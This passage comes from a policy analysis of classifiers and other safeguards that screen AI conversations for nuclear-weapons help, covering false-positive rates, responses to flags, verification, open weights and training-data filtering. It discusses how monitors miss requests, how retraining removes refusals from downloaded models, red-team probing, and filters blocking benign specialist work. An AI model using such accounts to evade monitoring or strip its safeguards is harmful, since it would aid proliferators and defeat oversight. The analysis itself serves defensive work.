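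The number of benign conversations matters most. If the filter flagged none of the 500 benign conversations in each of the six subjects, its false positive rate would be below about 0.1 percent overall, assuming the subjects are equally common in practice, and below 0.6 percent in each subject. About 100 concerning conversations per subject would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within roughly five percentage points.

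Writing 3,000 conversations would take many specialists weeks, and their time is expensive. A developer could start with the 1,239 textbook questions in NuclearQAv2. If the filter flagged none of them, its false positive rate on similar questions would probably be below about 0.25 percent, a much tighter limit than the 2025 test gives.

Sampling real traffic, as Anthropic did for its cyber filter, could provide most of the benign conversations. The sample would have to include conversations that the nuclear filter did not flag, because flagged conversations alone cannot be used to measure misses or the false positive rate. A language model could sort the conversations first, but it might share the filter's blind spots, and it would have no access to the secrets behind the indicators. Its judgments would need checking against the experts' labels on the written set.

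The filter's developers saw the test conversations before the final run in 2025, and they should not see them in the next test. A laboratory or federal auditor could hold the sealed set, run the filter on it once, and publish the number of errors of each kind. Results for several thresholds would be more useful than a single pair of percentages, because they would show how many engineers the company has to inconvenience to catch each additional concerning request. The benign half could be made public after the first run so that other developers could try their own filters on it. Each later version of Anthropic's filter would need some new questions.

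## From a flagged conversation to a decision

After a filter scores a conversation as concerning, the developer still has to decide what to do about it. That decision affects users at least as much as the filter's error rates do. For example, a false flag would barely affect a reactor engineer if it were only logged, but the engineer could lose days of work if it closed their account.

### What a company can do with a flag

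| Response | If the flag is wrong | If the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation | The user notices nothing but loses some privacy | The user gets the answer, and the company has a record |
| Send it to a human reviewer | A stranger reads a private conversation | A person can weigh the context and choose the next step |
| Warn the user | The user is annoyed or discouraged | The warning may put off a curious amateur |
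| Block the answer | The user loses the answer | The company withholds this answer |
| Reroute to a weaker model | The user gets a somewhat worse answer | The user gets only the help the weaker model can give |
| Suspend the account | The user loses access for all work, including unrelated work | The company stops all further help through that account |

A company can combine these, for example by logging every flag, sending repeated flags to a person and blocking only the highest-scoring conversations. The right mix depends partly on how quickly harm could follow. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), someone without expertise who wanted a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A nuclear weapon would presumably take longer, because the builder also needs nuclear material.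 A company that reads flagged conversations a day late could therefore still cut off most of the help.

That makes after-the-fact monitoring a more reasonable choice for nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, which an AI agent may finish in hours. But Anthropic concedes that some people might get a useful plan in one short session. An engineer in a state weapons program might need the answer to only one hard question. Monitoring would come too late in both cases.

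Monitoring can use a larger and slower filter than one that has to keep up with a chat, but it requires the company to store conversations. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It deletes the data after that in almost all cases, and it logs each time a person looks at the data. A weapons project could easily last longer than 30 days, so the company would have to keep flagged conversations longer to compare them with later ones.

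### How Anthropic has used the nuclear filter

In August 2025 Anthropic described the nuclear filter as an experimental addition to its safeguards that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". The *Morning Briefing* (2025) from Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex, described the plan as blocking concerning conversations, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention blocking.

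Anthropic has not disclosed the percentage or whether it sampled conversations or users. If the filter scored a random 10 percent of conversations, it would miss nine out of ten concerning ones, but someone who had 20 such conversations would still have an 88 percent chance of having at least one scored. If it instead scored all conversations from a random 10 percent of users, it would miss nine out of ten would-be proliferators, however often they asked.

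Anthropic does not appear to have announced any change since then. The system card for Fable 5, a public document on the model's abilities and safeguards, mentions filters that block harmful chemical and biological uses on all of Anthropic's recent leading models. It also lists new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the copying of Anthropic's models, and the development of rival ones, but none for nuclear weapons. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe does cover nuclear weapons, but it blocked nothing in its trial. Anthropic may have since begun blocking nuclear conversations with that system or with the filter it built with NNSA, but there is no public evidence of this. Claude can also refuse a nuclear question because of its training, without any filter.

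### What happened on real traffic

The filter's best-documented mistakes involved conversations about the news. Many people asked Claude about nuclear weapons during what Anthropic calls "recent events in the Middle East", and the filter flagged some conversations that only concerned those events. Anthropic does not name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Someone following that story would naturally ask about enrichment, underground plants and how close Iran was to a bomb.

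Anthropic corrected these flags with hierarchical summarization, in which a language model summarizes conversations and then summarizes the summaries, so that a reviewer can consider many conversations together. A question about how far a country has enriched its uranium may look suspicious on its own but looks ordinary beside a hundred similar questions from the same week, or beside the same user's questions about oil prices and the United Nations. Anthropic doesn't specify which kind of grouping it used, but with the added context the system correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

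A second check like this can help a great deal when concerning conversations are rare. In the earlier illustration, a filter with a 0.1 percent false positive rate screens a million nuclear conversations, 100 of them concerning. It flags about 95 concerning conversations and 1,000 benign ones. If summarization then cleared 95 percent of the benign ones and kept 95 percent of the concerning ones, about 90 true flags and 50 false ones would remain, raising precision from 9 percent to 64 percent. The 95 percent figures for summarization are invented, because Anthropic has not published how many flags it cleared or whether it cleared any by mistake.

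Summarization covers only conversations the filter has flagged, so it cannot recover the ones the filter missed. A summary may also leave out the one alarming detail in a long technical exchange. Summarization works best once similar conversations have accumulated, which suits monitoring but would not help a student waiting for an answer.

The other published result is more encouraging. The filter flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's red teamers sent to Claude during their routine work, without knowing the filter was running. This was a better test than the synthetic prompts in one respect, because the testers could not have tailored their questions to the filter. But professional testers trying to provoke a model may ask more bluntly than a careful proliferator would. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts the testers sent or whether the filter missed any.

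Anthropic also writes that the filter "still performed well" on real traffic, but it gives no error rates to support this. The two anecdotes show that the filter can detect some dangerous requests and that it misclassifies at least one kind of harmless conversation as dangerous, but they don't show how often either happens.

### When a flag justifies action

A simple rule from decision theory relates the response to the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a conversation is concerning, given everything the company knows about it. Let C_fp be the loss from a false positive (acting against a benign user) and C_fn the loss from a miss (helping a dangerous one). Assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

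If the company acts, it makes a mistake only when the user is benign, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_fn. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* × C_fn > (1 − *p*) × C_fp

Adding *p* × C_fp to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The company should act when the probability is above 50 percent if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and above 1 percent if a miss is 99 times as bad.

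Developers can easily misapply this rule in two ways. The first is to treat the filter's score as the probability that a conversation is concerning. About 73 percent of the prompts in the August 2025 test were concerning. Suppose a score meant a 90 percent chance that a prompt in that test was concerning. If only one in 10,000 real conversations is concerning, the same score means a chance of about 0.03 percent. Developers have to adjust scores for how rare concerning conversations are in real use before comparing them with a threshold.

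The second mistake is to treat the harm from a miss as equal to the harm from a nuclear explosion. The formula should use the harm that this particular answer would add, which depends partly on what the user could find elsewhere and how much else they would still need. If it used the full harm of an explosion, the threshold would fall almost to zero and the company would block nearly everything.

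Two examples show how the rule works. All the numbers are invented, and one unit is the cost of wrongly refusing a student's question.

In the first request, someone asks why a reactor has control rods. Any introductory textbook explains this, so answering would do little harm even if the person were planning a weapon, say 10 units. The threshold for blocking is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9 percent. The chance that such a question comes from a weapons program might be one in 100,000, so the model should answer.

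In the second request, a user who names no employer wants help planning a plant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Blocking a real engineer does 20 units of harm, because the work is valuable and harder to do without help. Helping a weapons program does 10,000 units of harm. The threshold is 20 / (20 + 10,000), or 0.2 percent. If one in 100 people who send this request is dangerous, the risk is above the threshold and the company should not simply answer.

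The next table compares four options, whereas the rule compares only two at a time. It is based on the assumption that a weaker model means a loss of 0.1 units for the student and 4 for the engineer, and gives a dangerous user half as much help. Review means checking who the user is and what the project is for. In the table, the delay is a loss of 3 units for a legitimate user, the staff time is a loss of 2 units for the company, and review stops 90 percent of dangerous users.

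| Response | Expected cost, control rod question | Expected cost, plant request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Reroute to a weaker model | 0.1 | 54 |
| Block | 1 | 20 |
| Review | 5 | 15 |

Answering is by far the best response to the student. For the plant request, review is slightly better than blocking, but only if the check stops at least about 85 percent of dangerous users. The result also depends on *p*. With these values, the company should answer everyone if fewer than about 0.06 percent of such users are dangerous, block if more than about 1.5 percent are, and review if the share is in between.

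Nobody knows these numbers for real nuclear requests, so a developer shouldn't expect the formula to produce a precise threshold. The formula is more useful for working out which facts would change a decision. For example, a more capable model can give a dangerous user more help, which makes a miss more harmful and lowers the threshold. Anthropic followed the same logic in cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than earlier models, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some benign work.

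### A cheap screen and a careful check

A company that wants to act on flags immediately has to score every conversation while the user waits, and running a careful filter on that much text takes a lot of compute. A two-stage filter, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, first screens every conversation with a check that needs little compute, then runs the careful filter only on the conversations the screen selects.

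The screen can pass along some benign conversations because the second stage clears most of them, but it must miss very few concerning ones because the second stage reviews only what the screen passes along. Suppose the screen passes along 99 percent of concerning conversations and 5 percent of benign ones, and the second stage flags 96 percent of those concerning conversations and 2 percent of those benign ones. Together they catch 95 percent of concerning conversations (0.99 × 0.96) and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of benign ones (0.05 × 0.02).

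Anthropic has published some costs for its filters in other fields:

| System | Effect on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025, one stage | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% more than running the model alone |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, two stages | 0.05% of traffic flagged | About 40 times less than a single filter that reads the whole exchange |
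| Fable 5's filters at launch, June 2026 | Triggered in under 5% of sessions | Not published |

Cunningham and colleagues' screen sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which would cut that stage's work about 18-fold. The rest of the 40-fold saving presumably comes from using a smaller model in the second stage.

The rate for Fable 5 is not comparable to that of Cunningham and colleagues, which is a hundred times lower. Anthropic counts sessions in which a filter triggered at least once, including correct triggers, and a session can contain many requests. If a filter flagged one request in 1,000 at random, it would trigger in about 5 percent of sessions with 50 requests each. Fable 5's filters also covered many more topics, including most biology and chemistry questions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called their range sometimes comically broad.

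Updating a filter can also raise its false positive rate for specialists. In 2025 Anthropic tested how quickly it could retrain its filters after testers found a weakness. Building the new filter took under an hour, and the attacks' success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. But the new filter blocked 21.5 percent of the harmless questions in a graduate-level biology set, up from 17.9 percent. Anthropic thought more training on harmless advanced biology could probably fix this. A developer of nuclear filters should run the same kind of check on graduate-level reactor physics after every update.

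The cyber filters for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also consist of a probe followed by a language model. Anthropic wrote in June that the probe passes along "suspicious" traffic, but by September described it as passing along traffic related to cybersecurity. Only the wording may have changed, but the September description suggests a useful design for nuclear subjects. The probe would pick out conversations about nuclear topics, which is fairly easy, and the language model would make the hard judgment about their purpose.

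This design would add little computing because nuclear conversations are rare. If they made up one conversation in 1,000, a second check that used as much computing as the conversation itself would add only 0.1 percent to the total. The company could therefore use a large model for the second stage and give it detailed instructions for classifying isotope production, arms control and the other civilian subjects that a smaller filter tends to mistake for weapons work.

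Long tasks are harder to police than single questions. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit software flaws over as many as 300 turns. The filters flagged 407 of the 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Some of those turns were probably harmless preparation. An agent running reactor simulations might finish several calculations in 27 turns, which is another reason to check the input files before the first run.

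### Fallback to a weaker model

In Anthropic's apps, most of Fable's filters send flagged requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, and the user gets a notice. For programmers who build on Fable, Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason with a category, but they can choose to have the weaker model answer automatically.

A false positive does much less harm when the system falls back to an older model than when it blocks the request, because an engineer still gets a competent answer. A company can therefore set a lower threshold for fallback than for blocking. Notifying the engineer of the switch also helps them judge how much to trust the answer and whether to ask elsewhere.

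But fallback protects people only if the weaker model is much less dangerous. Anthropic had evidence of such a difference in cybersecurity. It reported that Fable 5's underlying model, without its safeguards, built a working attack on the Firefox browser in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The company concluded that Fable 5, with its filters running, gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

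No public test compares how much the two models could help with a nuclear weapon. If Opus 4.8 can explain reprocessing nearly as well as Fable can, rerouting a request about a plant to Opus would achieve little. NNSA could measure the difference in its classified tests and tell Anthropic in which broad subjects fallback reduces the risk. Until then, fallback is sensible for borderline academic questions but not for requests that Anthropic has good reason to think are dangerous.

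### Different safeguards for verified users

Anthropic sells its strongest model as Fable, which is open to the public, and as Mythos, which is for approved users. The two have identical weights and differ in the filters and other safeguards around the model.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026 and offered it to a small group of companies that defend important software and infrastructure. It planned a separate program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. In September it said that vetted biologists could use Mythos 5.1 through a Life Sciences Verification Program and that a similar program for security work would follow. By November both programs were running and had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organizations that do beneficial work in either field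 can apply.

Verification gives the company evidence the conversation lacks. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than another recent model, Claude Opus 5, so the check has to happen outside the chat. In 2025 Anthropic described how it vetted users who needed a model without the usual real-time filters. Staff examined whether the organization was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information.

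A dangerous person might pass the vetting, or steal the digital key that an approved organization uses to reach the model. Anthropic considers this kind of misuse unlikely, but to guard against it, the company keeps monitoring approved customers, pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and sets security requirements.

Anthropic also provides some of Mythos's abilities through a narrower product, Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's large business customers can use it, even those without direct access to Mythos. Anthropic can offer it more widely than the model because the product limits what customers can ask for.

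### The case for a nuclear program

Anthropic does not appear to offer a verification program for nuclear professionals. An isotope producer or reactor company could presumably ask for an individual exemption if a filter blocked its work, and the Energy Department's laboratories have their own arrangements with Anthropic. But if the nuclear filter still only monitors traffic, companies may not need an exemption. A verification program would then mainly help Anthropic interpret flags, since a reviewer who knew that an account belonged to a fuel company could quickly close a false alarm.

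The best argument for a program is that knowing a user's employer and project can often settle hard cases that the text alone can't. Nuclear work is also unusually easy to verify. Reactors need licenses, few companies produce medical isotopes on a large scale, and the software center at Oak Ridge already checks the institution and stated purpose of everyone who requests its simulation codes. In the plant example, a check that stops most dangerous users is better than answering everyone or blocking everyone.

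There are serious objections to vetting nuclear professionals for access to detailed help. The people best placed to misuse it may have excellent credentials, as A. Q. Khan did, and engineers in a state weapons program may officially hold civilian jobs. Approval could also lead users to share material that doesn't belong on a commercial system, such as unpublished enrichment designs or classified information. Export rules would complicate access for foreign engineers, including many at universities. And nobody has shown that current filters cause nuclear professionals enough trouble to justify the expense of vetting them.

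A small program limited to civilian tasks would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic could approve an organization for a subject, such as isotope production or reactor safety analysis, much as its biology program removed some safeguards and kept others. Approval should never cover the design of nuclear explosives, because no civilian job requires it. For help with reprocessing or enrichment plants, Anthropic should approve each project separately after checking the export rules.

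For many other users, a narrow product might be enough, such as a tool that only checks shielding calculations or searches licensing documents. It would need far less vetting than an unrestricted model. Before building either, Anthropic could publish whether its nuclear filter blocks anything and give professionals a simple way to report mistaken refusals. If it received few complaints from plants, laboratories and universities, it could spend the money on better filters instead.

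## How AI developers differ in their treatment of nuclear content

Anthropic's filter covers only conversations with Claude. Someone Claude refuses can ask a rival's model the same question, or download a model and run it privately. The value of the work with NNSA therefore depends partly on what other developers do.

### What the companies' own policies cover

Large developers publish frameworks that name the severe dangers they watch for. Several group nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological weapons under the label CBRN.

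| Developer | Framework and date | Nuclear misuse | Who tests for it | Nuclear filter on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Covered only in the second | NNSA until at least early 2026, results unpublished | Yes, announced August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Studied, but not formally tracked | The company, with unclassified questions | None described |
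| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Tracked as part of CBRN | The company and outside testers | None described |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Covered by rules on what the model refuses | Published tests are biological and chemical | Filters described for biology and chemistry |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (February 2025) | Not tracked | The company, in a combined weapons test of Llama 4 | None described |
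| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Tracked as part of CBRN | The company; a May 2026 agreement allows classified government tests | None described |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Tracked as part of CBRN | The company and outside specialists | None described |

Most of these frameworks date from 2025, and some have probably changed since. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

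OpenAI's 2023 draft tracked all four kinds of CBRN weapon. In April 2025 the company kept biology and chemistry as a tracked category and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research. Its earlier nuclear testing included 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering that touched on proliferation, which it used to test its o1 model, released in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged that it had used no classified information and that a full assessment would need the Energy Department's help. In January 2025 it announced a partnership with the national laboratories that included nuclear security work, with OpenAI researchers who hold clearances advising on safety. The partnership might have given OpenAI a way to get something like NNSA's indicators, but the company has not announced a nuclear filter.

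A company that tracks CBRN risks as a group may have done little to test its models on nuclear content. WMDP, a public benchmark that many developers use to measure dangerous knowledge, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but has no nuclear questions. A long "CBRN" evaluation can consist almost entirely of questions about viruses or toxic chemicals.

Law may now matter more than the companies' own priorities. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines to include expert-level help with nuclear weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists CBRN among the risks that signatories must assess, and every company in the table except Meta signed at least the code's safety chapter. A company that leaves nuclear weapons out of its voluntary policy can therefore still have a duty to consider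 them.

AI developers' rules for users mostly ban weapons work without restricting civilian nuclear work. OpenAI prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, including nuclear ones, and xAI prohibits developing weapons of mass destruction. Google allows educational and scientific exceptions to its rules.

Meta's rules for Llama 4 are unusual in treating the whole civilian nuclear industry as a hazard. They prohibit activities that risk death or injury, and list "nuclear industries or applications" among the examples. A power company that wanted to use Llama to search its maintenance records would need a lawyer to tell it whether the prohibition applies. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies, so a nuclear weapons laboratory may have clearer permission to use the model than a civilian reactor operator does.

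### Anthropic's unpublished nuclear results

Anthropic has done more than any other developer to describe a nuclear safeguard, yet nuclear weapons are missing from most of its recent safety documents. This is partly because Anthropic covers nuclear and radiological threats in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's law and other regulations. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a shorter list of thresholds, which concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems, and AI that automates research. The policy mentions weapons development only as an example of a field that automated research could speed up, and for now Anthropic evaluates the automated research threshold only on AI research.

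The policy requires a public risk report every three to six months, and these reports cover the threats on the short list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a section for each of four threats, none of them nuclear. The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more puzzling because it refers to both frameworks but describes only chemical and biological weapons tests. In the biological tests, experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, and it scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic considers notable. No comparable nuclear figure appears to be public for any Claude model.

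Anthropic has given two kinds of explanation. One is secrecy. The title of the weapons section in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 named all four types of CBRN weapons, though Anthropic built its threat models around biology. The company said there that it ran no nuclear evaluations itself. NNSA ran them and shared only high-level measurements and guidance with Anthropic, which did not publish the results.

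The other explanation is that Anthropic may give nuclear weapons a lower priority. When it strengthened its protections for Opus 4, it made biological weapons a major initial focus because the consequences could be so severe. According to an appendix to the February risk report, the company prioritizes threats that combine high damage with high likelihood, give AI a clear role beyond that of other technology, and involve scenarios consistent with history. The appendix contains no conclusion about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's reasoning may be that a bomb needs material no chatbot can supply and that no terrorist group has ever built one. That would justify spending less effort on nuclear risks than on biological ones, but Anthropic should say so if this is the reason.

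Secrecy is a good reason to withhold scores, but a weaker reason to omit the subject altogether. Anthropic could state whether NNSA tested a given model, in which month, and whether the results led to any change in safeguards. None of this would obviously reveal a weapons secret. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact information for national security but commits it to disclosing that each redaction exists. One appendix of the February report is withheld entirely for public safety, though nothing connects it to nuclear weapons.

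The omission has mattered more since the government broke with Anthropic in early 2026. Fable 5 and its successors came out after NNSA paused its work with the company's models. Readers cannot tell from the public documents whether anyone with access to nuclear secrets has tested these newer models.

### What became of the plan to share the filter

In August 2025 Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, and hoped that any developer could use its partnership with NNSA as a blueprint for working with the agency. The forum's members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse*.

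Little public work has followed from this. The Frontier Model Forum's page for its nuclear program lists one news item, the Axios article about Anthropic's announcement. The Forum's January *Research Update* (2026) links to Anthropic's account of the filter as one example of a possible safeguard but does not discuss how to build another.

At the Forum's 2025 workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, specialists pointed out that weapons risks are hard to assess without nuclear expertise and classified information, so the Forum spent much of its effort studying the security of civilian materials and plants instead. The experts considered the most severe outcomes to be theft of material that could be used in a bomb and sabotage that releases a lot of radiation. They worried that AI could help an attacker combine scattered public information about a site, plan an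 attack or deceive the staff.

This work is useful, but it avoids the obstacle that NNSA's indicators were meant to overcome. It also calls for a different filter, because someone planning a theft might ask about shift patterns, contractors and delivery routes without mentioning physics, and indicators of weapons development would probably miss that. The Forum itself doubts that AI models are the best place to intervene. It suggests that testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear sites may deserve more attention than testing models, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting hold of material.

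No other company appears to have announced a filter based on the NNSA approach. Some may have adopted one quietly, since neither a company nor NNSA has to disclose such an arrangement. Another developer would need the indicator list and officials with time to check the results, and the Forum can provide neither.

Anthropic's side of the project may also have wound down before its dispute with the government, since by December 2025 it was listing the filter among its "past projects" with the Energy Department. Anthropic noted in July 2026 that the Forum plans to share information beyond its formal members. That could help xAI, which BABL AI does not list as a member, and smaller developers with no relationship to NNSA. The simplest remedy would be for NNSA to offer its list to every large American developer on the same terms, so that none has to negotiate for it or depend on a competitor.

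### When anyone can download the model

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and many Chinese developers have published the weights of some of their models.

Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter, and whoever runs the model decides whether to add one. A hospital or university might add one, but a person seeking weapons help would not. The developer also cannot review flagged conversations, suspend accounts or switch users to a weaker model. If it later finds the model is more dangerous than it thought, it cannot recall the downloaded copies.

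A downloaded model keeps its tendency to refuse, because training builds that tendency into the weights. But anyone with a copy can train it further, and researchers have repeatedly found that modest retraining removes most refusals while leaving the model's knowledge intact. Refusal training therefore helps prevent casual misuse of a downloaded model but does little to stop someone determined to misuse it.

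Keeping the weights private solves this problem only as long as nobody steals them. In its February risk report, Anthropic describes security meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. These protections are not designed to stop the most capable state attackers, because that would take more than the company has achieved so far. This gap matters for nuclear weapons because the actors most able to use detailed help are governments, which may already have material and engineers. A government that stole the weights would have Claude without any filter.

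### Removing the material before training

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they process a very large collection of text. In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous documents from that collection before pretraining. Users cannot switch off this safeguard because it works by leaving the knowledge out of the model.

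The most thorough public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some on the full collection and others on a version without documents on dangerous biology. To find these documents, the researchers searched for a list of technical terms, then used a small language model to classify the documents that contained them. This filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

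The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the other models on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. But they could still use the missing information if the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so data filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web or read a user's files.

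Anthropic's own experiment produced a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), removed documents that an automated system judged harmful from the training data and tested the resulting model on CBRN questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing would give 25 percent, filtering removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

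(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Performance on harmless subjects barely changed. This is the more relevant experiment for nuclear weapons because they were among its targets, but the published figure combines all four kinds of weapon. The effect for nuclear weapons alone could be larger or close to zero. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge to begin with, so the result is a poor guide to what filtering would do in a much stronger model.

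In a third experiment, described in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology, which overlaps with it. They compared dropping whole documents from the training data with dropping only the medical words and passages inside them. Dropping only the words and passages did less damage to biology for the same loss of medicine, and it worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. However, their models were small by commercial standards, and they chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

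Some developers already filter their training data. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that it had removed harmful material from the training data with CBRN filters it had developed for GPT-4o. To estimate the worst case, its researchers also trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, but not in nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum considers data filtering promising but regards its effectiveness as an open research question.

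### Why the shared physics gets in the way

Harmful knowledge is harder to isolate in nuclear subjects than in virology, where an expert can name particular pathogens and techniques that few other people need to read about. A model trained without the equations that reactors and weapons share could not explain why control rods work. Reprocessing chemistry appears in papers on waste disposal, and data on plutonium appears in papers on fuel. Even for the security of nuclear sites, the Forum's experts found it difficult to identify specialist knowledge that is harmful in isolation.

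Rathi and Radford's method would help where a sensitive paragraph sits inside an ordinary paper, but not where the sensitive knowledge follows from ordinary physics. A model that has learned the general theory well can apply it to a case missing from its training data, and stronger models do this better. A data filter also has no single document to remove when a secret emerges from a collection of harmless facts, a related problem that the secrecy rules already account for.

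Someone also has to decide which documents are dangerous. NNSA's indicators describe conversations, and a request for help looks quite different from a journal article. Officials could label documents much more accurately than a company could, but the no-comment rule prevents them from telling a company which public pages to delete. NNSA might get around this by sharing broad categories that mix sensitive pages with many harmless ones, but the company would then remove more civilian material.

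The more documents repeat a sensitive fact, the more likely a data filter is to miss at least one of them. Suppose 20 documents state the same fact and the filter has a 95 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. It then has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of catching all 20, and on average it misses one. One copy may be too few for a model to learn from, but a fact that has been public for decades may appear in hundreds of documents.

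The same repetition makes false positives less harmful in a data filter than in a conversation filter. If a data filter wrongly deletes 1 percent of the articles on reactor physics, the model can learn the same material from the other 99 percent, and no student gets a refusal. But the errors could cluster in one topic. A data filter that flags the word "plutonium" could remove most of what a model would have learned about used fuel, and the model might then answer an engineer's question confidently and wrongly.

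For these reasons a developer should leave physics, reactor engineering and mainstream fuel chemistry in the training data and remove only documents that are mainly about making weapons work. This would make a downloaded model less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask for, but it would not stop an expert, who could supply the missing details or let the model search for them.

Nobody appears to have published a test of training-data filtering for nuclear subjects alone, but one would be simple to design. A laboratory could train two small models that differ only in whether weapons documents were removed from the training data, then give both the civilian questions in NuclearQAv2. NNSA could test the same models with its own questions in a classified setting and publish only the size of the difference. If the filtered model did about as well on the civilian questions but clearly worse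 on NNSA's, developers that publish weights would have a nuclear safeguard that still works after the model is downloaded.

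## Whether formal secrecy makes nuclear filtering easier than biological filtering

Most published complaints about over-blocking by AI filters come from biologists, possibly because there is an official boundary between secret and public knowledge in the nuclear field but not in biology.

There is a good case that formal secrecy makes nuclear filtering easier than biological filtering. A statute defines secret nuclear information, one department administers the statute, and officials have applied the rules to documents for eight decades. Part 1045 gives outsiders a rough outline of what is secret and what is not. When Anthropic needed criteria for a nuclear filter, it could go to a single agency whose staff knew the secrets. A company that wants the same help in biology has to consult many specialists, who work mostly from public papers and disagree about which ones are dangerous. The US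 government keeps some work on defense against biological weapons secret, but no agency classifies biology as a field.

### What biology has instead of classification

The oldest controls in biology are lists, which mainly cover materials. US laboratories must register before they can hold the pathogens and toxins on the select agent list, and the Commerce Control List restricts what companies may export. Anyone may read or publish a paper about a listed virus, and thousands of scientists do.

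Federal policy on dual-use research, which is legitimate work whose results could also cause harm, has just changed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. The policy also bans funding for research in countries of concern and requires a risk assessment for some other work abroad.

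Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas the new policy focuses on what an experiment might lead to. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project could have one of the seven outcomes. If it could, an independent body reviews the project and should normally answer within 90 days. That body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no such risk. A scientist who fails to recognize and report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

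The policy is much weaker outside federally funded laboratories. It encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, and it suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky manuscripts. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. An AI developer therefore can't rely on it to decide what a chatbot may explain.

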